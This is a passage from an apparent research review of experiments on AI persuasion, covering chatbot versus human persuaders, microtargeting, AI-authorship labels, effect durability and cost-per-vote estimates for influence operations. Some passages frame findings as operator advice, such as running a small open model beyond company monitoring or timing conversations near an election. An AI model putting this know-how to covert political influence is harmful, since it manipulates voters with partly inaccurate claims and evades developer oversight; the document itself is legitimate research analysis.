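In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used a system of AI agents to carry out a meta-analysis on a similar question, which gave a larger estimate of 0.143 standard deviations. But they asked the system to compare AI messages with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which could include controls that make no attempt to persuade. The system also wrongly included a study of which messages people preferred. Its estimate is therefore a less reliable guide to uplift than that of Hölbling and colleagues.

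An experiment with newer models did find AI-assisted writing more persuasive. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked British adults to list their reasons for a political opinion and then write a paragraph explaining it. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from the same list, and the participant could edit it. In June 2026, 7,996 other people read some of these paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 0–100 scale than the ones people wrote themselves.

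That average does not describe a typical pair of paragraphs, because the researchers chose the 200 pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer the most and the 200 in which it had changed them the least. AI had an advantage of 2.87 points in the first group and no detectable advantage in the second. AI generally changed impressions more when the person's own paragraph was weaker. For example, it made writers who had seemed unconfident sound much more confident, but did little for those who already sounded confident.

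AI assistance also roughly quadrupled the odds that readers thought the writer was a native English speaker. This could help a foreign operator pose as a local, although the experiment did not test foreign writers.

Even an advantage of 1.41 points would win a small operation few extra votes. If a gain of 1.41 points on an attitude scale added 1.41 percentage points to the vote among readers, which is a generous assumption, the operation in the earlier worked example would win about 560 votes on top of the 2,000 it moved.

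The models in this experiment were among the best available in mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. AI has a clearer advantage in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat even expert human persuaders.

### Personalised messages

AI could also make it practical to write a different message for every reader, which is known as microtargeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this by giving GPT-4 up to nine facts about each participant, such as age, education and party. GPT-4 then wrote each one a message about one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Other participants read a generic message or one tailored to a person with different characteristics.

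The tailored messages moved attitudes by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics moved them by 3.12 points. On China sanctions, the generic message was clearly more persuasive than the correctly tailored one, moving attitudes by 11.94 points compared with 7.29. Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader did not detectably make its messages more persuasive either.

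Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons. The best argument for a policy may be the same for almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what people in a given group believe, or treated them all as if they held the group's most common opinion. A message written for a stereotypical Democrat could put off many actual Democrats.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion in seven smaller studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for different personalities, and 120 people rated which of two advertisements they found more effective, such as one for extraverts and one for introverts. More extraverted people tended to prefer the advertisement for extraverts. The researchers found similar matches for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

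Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. In the iPhone study, people chose between an advertisement that suited them and one written for their opposite. The tailored advertisement could win without being better than a good generic one. The nearest equivalent in the GPT-4 experiment compared correctly and wrongly tailored messages. The correctly tailored ones also did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The iPhone study also measured which advertisement people preferred, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured participants' views on a policy. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has a similar limitation. Matching real political advertisements to readers' personalities predicted how persuasive readers rated them, but those ratings do not show that anyone's opinion changed.

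Later experiments have not found a consistent benefit from personalisation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that personalised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) describes two experiments in which charity appeals written by AI raised more money than those written by people. Personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one experiment, but appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse in both.

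In the GPT-4 experiment, a message tailored using wrong information about the reader had half the effect of a generic one. A foreign operator who has to guess who is behind an account may therefore do better to send everyone the same message.

### Does it help to label AI-written text?

If people distrust AI, telling them that a model wrote a message might make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

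The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views, whether they judged the message accurate, or whether they intended to share it. The experiment split its sample three ways, so it could have missed a small effect, but its results don't support the idea that a label removes most of a message's influence. The 9.74-point figure does not measure how much AI adds to persuasion, because nobody in the experiment read a message by a human author.

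Matz and colleagues found something similar in a 471-person follow-up to their iPhone study. People's personalities still predicted which advertisements they preferred when the researchers disclosed that GPT-3 had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

Labeling is also difficult in practice because covert operators have no reason to label their own text. A platform would have to identify the text as AI-written before labeling it, and readers are unlikely to notice by themselves. In the assault weapons experiment, 94.4% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, almost the same share as among those who read a human message.

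Warnings that teach people about AI may work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined several experiments in which people talked with an AI, and found that such warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 48.1%. The warnings did not detectably reduce people's overall trust in generative AI. It is less clear whether they would protect someone reading a covert post, since the reader may have no reason to suspect that AI wrote it.

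## How far can a conversation with an AI move people?

In the experiments below, people exchanged typed messages with a model that answered what they had just said.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged over all the models and methods tested, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8 points, close to the figure of 12 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

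Some participants read a 200-word message written by the model instead of talking to it. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation with the model moved them by 10.5, so about two thirds of the effect did not depend on conversation. Since AI and human writers produce about equally persuasive messages, the 3.6-point difference is a better guide to what AI adds over a human-written message than the full 10.5 points. Argyle and colleagues, however, found that messages delivered through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

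### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive on average, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model adding about 1.6 points. But among models that companies had already refined for public use, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its initial training on a large body of text.

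Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a given reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models, but only 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A covert operator could run a model of that size on its own computers, where no AI company could monitor or block it.

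The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to have the model concentrate on facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which canvassers ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points, which fits the weak results for personalised messages.

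An operator who combined the most effective model, prompt and training could move people by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and could move those who disagreed at the start by an estimated 26.1 points.

These gains came with more false statements. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and validated its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

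The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce dozens of facts in a few minutes gets more of them wrong. Accuracy is also an incomplete safeguard, because accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out, as David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

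### Can a chatbot change how people vote?

Chatbots, like human campaigns, change people's views on policy more easily than their choice of candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election.

In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump, and the conversations moved them by about 3 points. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes. They say this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the effect remained 41 days later.

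A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), as the paper was then called, objected in the published reviews that moving from 100 to 98 is a small change for a committed supporter. The researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, a measure that shifts only when someone changes their answer. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

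These figures compare people who heard opposite sides, so they overstate the effect of talking to one chatbot rather than none. After the conversation, the share choosing the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris, 1.4 for Trump and 5.0 for Carney. These smaller changes are closer to what a single operation could expect, although they aren't measured against a control group that talked about something else.

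The American chatbots were also told to encourage their own candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the other side's. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, but opponents' did not fall detectably. The chatbots argued politely and were told to stay factual, so this result is weak evidence about operations that spread false information on when or how to vote.

In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects were far larger than the 3 points in the presidential race. They ranged from about 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views.

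Factual argument also mattered in this study. In Canada, the share choosing Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with the standard chatbot, but by 2.5 points when the researchers barred it from using facts and evidence. In the United States, the chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris.

### AI against human persuaders

The earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than a video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, but newer models do better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) again tested support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. Four models from mid-2025 raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video was about as effective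 as the one in the earlier experiment, so the chatbots' lead came from better chatbots rather than a weaker video.

On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved people by 13.6 points. The researchers estimated the effect of a campaign advertisement at 5.9 points, but they took that figure from the earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The chatbots also had more time to make their case, since the videos lasted a minute at most and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words. The model never refused to persuade in this first experiment.

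The most demanding comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg and another team first released in June 2026 and later updated. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 British participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten policy questions with a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

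The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the models. They began with ordinary online workers, then held a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited back the best tenth or so. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy questions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more per conversation the closer they came to matching AI. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best persuaders in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

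AI changed attitudes more than any of these groups did. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group, and how much larger AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
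| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was therefore between about one and a half and three times as persuasive as the people it might replace. It was more persuasive on all ten questions and in nearly every demographic and political group. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, the best, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 points, 4 points less than AI.

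In two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they were only 1 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance.

Even over ordinary online workers, AI's lead is considerably smaller than its total effect of about 13 points.

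### Speed, length and the number of claims

AI's lead disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The models answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, so a typical six-turn conversation contained nearly 1,800 words of argument. For another group of participants, the researchers made the models wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words per message. AI's lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

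Participants talked with the restricted models for as many turns as with the unrestricted ones, so fewer turns don't explain the loss. Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, the loss is good evidence that AI's advantage comes from how much it can say in the time available. It had no detectable advantage in skill per message, and the coached debaters matched it in fewer turns, 4.7 against 6.4. But the restriction changed speed and length together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

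The researchers think the volume matters because it carries more factual claims. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Participants also thought the restricted models made weaker arguments and taught them less. Participants' ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

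Making more claims could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but accuracy mattered little. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up.

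The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported gain implies that after coaching the debaters still made only about five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as restricted models that made 12.

Other evidence suggests more directly that facts are not what persuades people. Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the same fact-based instructions that had worked best in the study of 707 issues, and found no overall benefit. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but they cut the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7 and that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had no association with attitude change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest association.

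Those ratings are weaker evidence than the prompt experiment, because a chatbot may suggest a next step only after the other person has begun to agree. A rating for citing evidence is also not a count of claims, since a message can contain many facts without naming a source. Chen, Kalla and Le tested only two issues, but their results still show that an instruction to use more facts can backfire with some models. The best-supported conclusion is that AI gains from saying a lot quickly. It is plausible, but less certain, that the extra text works because of the facts in it.

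### How long the effects last

Attitudes drift partway back after these conversations. In the study of 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and Lin and colleagues found a similar share after 41 days.

The longest follow-up comes from the study comparing AI with human persuaders. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, at least five months after their conversation and usually about 10. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced AI's lead to 1.5 points. AI's remaining effect was distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' effect was not.

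AI's effect shrank to 14% of its original size and the human persuaders' effect to 5%, but the human estimate is too uncertain to show that opinions formed in conversation with AI last longer. The researchers found no sign that AI's effect faded faster, though they had reason to expect it would. A rapid stream of long messages leaves people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner.

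An operation aimed at an election would therefore do better to hold its conversations close to the vote. It might keep more than a third of the immediate effect if it held them a month before, but only about a seventh if it held them the previous winter. Suppose the operation in the worked example persuaded 100,000 people to have such a conversation. If each point on the attitude scale produced one vote per hundred people, which is a generous assumption, AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points would produce 1,500 more votes than human persuaders would have won from the same conversations. Talking to the same people repeatedly might have a larger effect, but these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

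### From opinions to actions

An operation may want people to act, which turns out to be a different task from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions about subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

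A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The most effective approach, which let the model choose among several techniques during the conversation, raised it by 23.7 points. In the first experiment, people also gave the organisation about 8 pence more of their bonus. The experiments did not include human persuaders for comparison, but the researchers note that the effects match or exceed many of those in earlier studies of canvassing and direct messages.

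The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Instructions to argue with facts about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. With so few data points, there could still be a moderate correlation. The 95% interval for the 15 combinations runs from about −0.5 to 0.55. The poor result for factual argument is more informative because the researchers assigned strategies at random.

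The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from supporters acting on views they already held. An operator who wants to fill a rally or a petition may therefore not need to persuade any opponents. A large effect on signatures is also not evidence that an operation has changed anyone's mind.

The comparison with human persuaders also tested whether persuasion changed what people did. Its fourth experiment used 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it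 by about 7 pence. The AI increased both the share of people who gave and the amount donors gave.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could detect no effect of either AI or the canvassers. This would matter to a charity seeking regular donors or a campaign that needs people to turn out months later, but much less to an operator who needs only one signature or payment, since the person has already acted before the effect fades.

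### Objections to the experiments

Participants may have changed their answers to please the researchers, particularly in the study by Lin and colleagues, where they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* replies that effects lasting for months are hard to explain this way. That is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up were real, but the 11 points that had gone by then could include some politeness as well as real changes of mind that faded. The donations and petition signatures are better evidence against the objection, because participants gave up money or handed over their email addresses.

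A more serious problem is that participants were paid for their attention. The researchers point out that participants could end the conversation after the second turn and that AI's lead also held in people's first session, before they had any practice. They accept that people who would never sign up for such a study might respond differently, and that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Whether people would start these conversations without payment affects reach and cost, but inattention would also reduce the effect per person. AI's lead over skilled people depends on participants reading several long messages. Someone who skims the first two lines of each reply gets something closer to the restricted version, which was no better than a coached debater.

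The human persuaders were also at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. Staff at a real operation could paste prepared arguments and so deliver more material in the same time. If AI's advantage comes from volume, that would narrow the gap, and the measured lead may overstate how much AI would add to an operation with good scripts. All the conversations were in text, and people might do better face to face or by phone.

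The persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas much political persuasion happens between people who know each other. The researchers acknowledge that AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a trusted doctor. This limitation matters less for influence operations, whose staff are usually strangers to their targets too. It would matter for an operation that spent months building a relationship before raising politics, which none of these experiments tested.

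Finally, the actions took little time or money. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus. The researchers say the results may not carry over to larger donations or to choosing a candidate. Lin and colleagues came closest to measuring votes, but they relied on what people said they would do. None of the researchers checked whether talking to an AI changed who turned out on election day.

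## What does it cost to reach and persuade one voter, with and without AI?

Most people in these experiments were paid for their attention. An influence operation has to get attention some other way, usually by buying it. Chen and colleagues, who found a chatbot and a video of a teacher about equally persuasive, also estimated the cost of persuading one voter outside a survey. Their May 2025 preprint put it at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives $48 to $75 for the chatbot and the same $100 for traditional methods. The figures below come from the preprint.

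### How the estimate works

The calculation divides the cost of getting a message to one person by the chance that it changes that person's mind. Chen and colleagues took that chance from their five-week follow-up, when both the chatbot and the video had raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 5 percentage points, or one extra supporter for every 20 people. They count each extra supporter as a vote, although the survey asked about a policy, not a candidate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so it is safer to read a "vote" here as one changed opinion.

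Chen and colleagues measured the cost of a conversation by running advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. They spent $199.74, and 55 people typed at least one message, so each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. At $3.68 per conversation and 20 conversations per vote, a vote costs about $74.

A second advertisement offered people $1 for a conversation and brought in 102 of them at $2.64 each, or $53 a vote. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation would cost about $2.39, or $48 a vote.

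Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of showing the video from the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Political consultants told them that a thousand views cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view. If every view had the full 5-point effect, a vote would cost $1. But people in the survey had to watch the video and were told to watch carefully. YouTube viewers would be less attentive, so the researchers cut the effect to 1% of its size in the survey, or 0.05 points. A vote then takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

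### The assumption that decides the ranking

The 1% is the lowest of the 12 expert estimates, which had a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose it because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect.

The table shows the cost of a vote when both methods keep the same share of their survey effect.

| Share of the survey effect that remains | Video, at 5 cents a view | Chatbot, at $3.68 a conversation |
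|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert answer) | $100 | $7,360 |
| 14% (median) | $7 | $526 |
| 60% (highest) | $1.67 | $123 |
| 100% (no cut) | $1 | $74 |

Chen and colleagues compared the $100 in the top row with the $74 in the bottom row. If the video keeps 14% of its survey effect in the real world, which is the median deflator, it costs about $7 a vote. That is a tenth of the chatbot's cost, even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. If both keep 14%, the chatbot costs 74 times as much as the video. A chatbot that keeps its full effect, with users recruited through unpaid advertisements, is cheaper than the video only if the video keeps less than about 1.4% of its effect.

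The comparison also depends on the price of a view. Google's figures for these advertisements are $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, far below the consultants' $50. At Google's prices, the video costs $5 to $16 a vote even with the 1% deflator, so the chatbot is cheaper per vote only if video views are expensive and the video persuades almost no one.

Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a bounding exercise, and it is informative as one. Even when the doubtful choices all favour the chatbot, a vote gained with it still costs about half to three quarters as much as one gained with the video. The calculation is a poor guide to which method is actually cheaper.

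The field trial of television advertisements on immigration and LGBTQ issues, described earlier, found an effect of about 0.01 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is about half a percentage point, ten times what Chen and colleagues assume. An effect of that size would imply a cost of $10 a vote if people saw the advertisements once, or $50 if they saw them five times. The average effect of campaign contact on candidate choice, 0.13 percentage points, would imply about $38 a vote. But its confidence interval includes zero, and if the true effect is zero, advertising would not win any votes, however much a campaign spent.

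The 5-point effect also came from a three-minute video, while the price is for an ordinary advertisement. The difference in length probably matters less than it seems, since the 30-to-60-second video that Chen, Kalla and Le tested later had about the same effect. But they measured opinions only right after people watched, so the shorter video's effect may have faded faster.

Newer chatbots are more persuasive, but not by enough to match video on cost. Four models from mid-2025 had about 1.5 times the effect of the video on immigration and 2.3 times the estimated effect of an advertisement on the minimum wage. If those advantages lasted, the uncut cost of a vote would fall from $74 to $49 or $32. To match a video at $7 a vote, a chatbot that costs $3.68 per conversation would have to lastingly change the minds of more than half the people it talked to.

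### Which deflator suits a conversation?

Cutting the chatbot's effect to 14%, as with the video, would partly count the same loss twice. Much of the video's deflator accounts for people who look away or leave the room. People who ignore an advertisement for a chatbot never start a conversation, and the $3.68 already includes the cost of showing them the advertisement.

But a chatbot's effect would shrink outside a survey. Chen and colleagues counted anyone who typed even one message, whereas a typical survey participant took four turns and typed about 100 words. Of the 102 people who answered the paid advertisement, 29 stopped after one message. If the same share of people in unpaid conversations stopped there and did not change their minds, the cost of a vote would rise from $74 to $103.

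The participants also differed. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. An invitation to discuss immigration may also attract people who already agree with the chatbot.

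Chen and colleagues did not check whether people recruited through the advertisements changed their minds, so we don't know how much to discount the effect measured in surveys. If a conversation that people choose to have retains between a quarter and three quarters of that effect, which seems a reasonable guess, a vote costs roughly $100 to $300. The price of a conversation is also uncertain because it is based on only 55 conversations, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about $2.80 to $4.90.

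### What AI makes cheaper

Inference made up 1.4% of the cost of a conversation. If inference had been free, a vote would have cost $73 instead of $74, and with a model ten times as expensive to run, it would have cost $83. Cheaper models will therefore save little for an operation that has to advertise to get conversations. Cheaper video production would not lower the $50 per thousand views either, because that money pays to show the advertisement, not to make it.

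AI saves far more when the alternative is a person typing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and the ordinary online workers earned £12 an hour, so each conversation cost £2.80 in wages. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about $3.60, the same as the advertising. Together they would come to $7.20 per conversation, and AI would halve that.

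The workers were also less persuasive. They moved opinions by 4.7 points right after the conversation, compared with about 13 for AI. On those figures, one changed opinion costs about $154 with a worker and $29 with AI. (These amounts are not comparable with the $74 above, which uses effects after five weeks.) The gap would be smaller for an operation that paid lower wages or had each worker hold several conversations at once. It would be larger with professional canvassers, who earned £140 an hour in the study, or about £33 per conversation.

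AI also removes the limit that staff time puts on the number of conversations. If each of the roughly 80 people on the Internet Research Agency's American project had spent 160 hours a month entirely on 14-minute conversations, together they could have held about 55,000 a month. An operator using a model can hold as many conversations as it can find people to talk to.

How much AI adds therefore depends on what the operator would have done otherwise. An operator that already relies on conversations could use AI to persuade several times as many people for the same money. But one that could have bought video advertising may gain nothing by switching to a chatbot. A covert operator may be unable to advertise either a video or a chatbot, since a platform that discovers who is paying can refuse the advertisement.

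### Why exposure may matter more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin, who co-authored several of the experiments on AI persuasion, thinks research has concentrated on how persuasive messages are, when the number of people who see them matters more. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in their effect on each person. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a very persuasive message with a typical audience.

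The results above fit this argument. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the most persuasive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved people by 18.7 points, 1.6 times as much as the least persuasive, Grok 4, which moved them by 11.8. Audience sizes differ much more. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes by Chen and colleagues' estimate. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people, almost 400 times as many, which would yield 21,000 votes with the 1% deflator and 294,000 with the 14% one.

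A more persuasive format can also have a smaller audience because it requires more effort from people. Meta showed the paid advertisement to 8,253 users, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, had a conversation of more than one message. For every thousand people who see such an advertisement, about nine have a conversation and 0.44 change their minds, even with no deflator applied to the chatbot's effect. A thousand views of the video would change 0.5 minds with the 1% deflator and 7 with the 14% one. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would yield 57,000 votes. They say this may be an upper limit because the advertisement came from a university, and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

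Tappin's argument may apply less well to chatbots, because it compares pieces of digital content with one another, and the gap in persuasiveness between a conversation and an advertisement could be much wider. If Chen and colleagues are right to cut the video's effect to 1%, a conversation is a hundred times as persuasive as a view of the video, and persuasiveness matters as much as exposure. Whether the argument applies to chatbots therefore depends largely on the same 1% figure as the cost comparison.

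The argument also applies less to small audiences. An operator who wants to influence the 30 members of a parliamentary committee can't gain by reaching more people, so it can only do better by being more persuasive. Operators also can't freely choose how many people they reach. A few posts reach millions, but nobody can reliably predict which, so an operator may find it easier to improve a message than to make it spread. An operator can buy an audience instead, but the cost grows with the number of people reached.

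*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Tappin co-wrote, cites this argument as a reason the large effects it reports may not carry over to mass persuasion. It adds that platforms control access to their users with login and identity checks, which they may tighten as AI improves, so a persuasive system may never reach the people it targets.

### Will people talk to a political chatbot?

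When researchers reported that chatbots could shift support for presidential candidates, Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with chatbots at all outside experiments. American campaigns have since tried to get voters to do so on a large scale by text message.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used an AI texting service, Convos, to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). One message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. KSL's *Political campaigns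 are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

That is about one reply for every 110 texts. If each text cost 3.3 cents, a reply would cost as much as a conversation through Meta's advertisements. If 10,000 conversations had the 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, they would have won Taylor 500 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, but without a control group, no one can tell how many votes the texts changed, if any.

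Other companies report rates close to the 0.9% from the Meta advertisement. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector Political, says in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He also says that 5–10% of people reply and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5–2% of recipients have a long exchange. These figures come from companies that sell the service or from their clients, and they don't all define a conversation in the same way.

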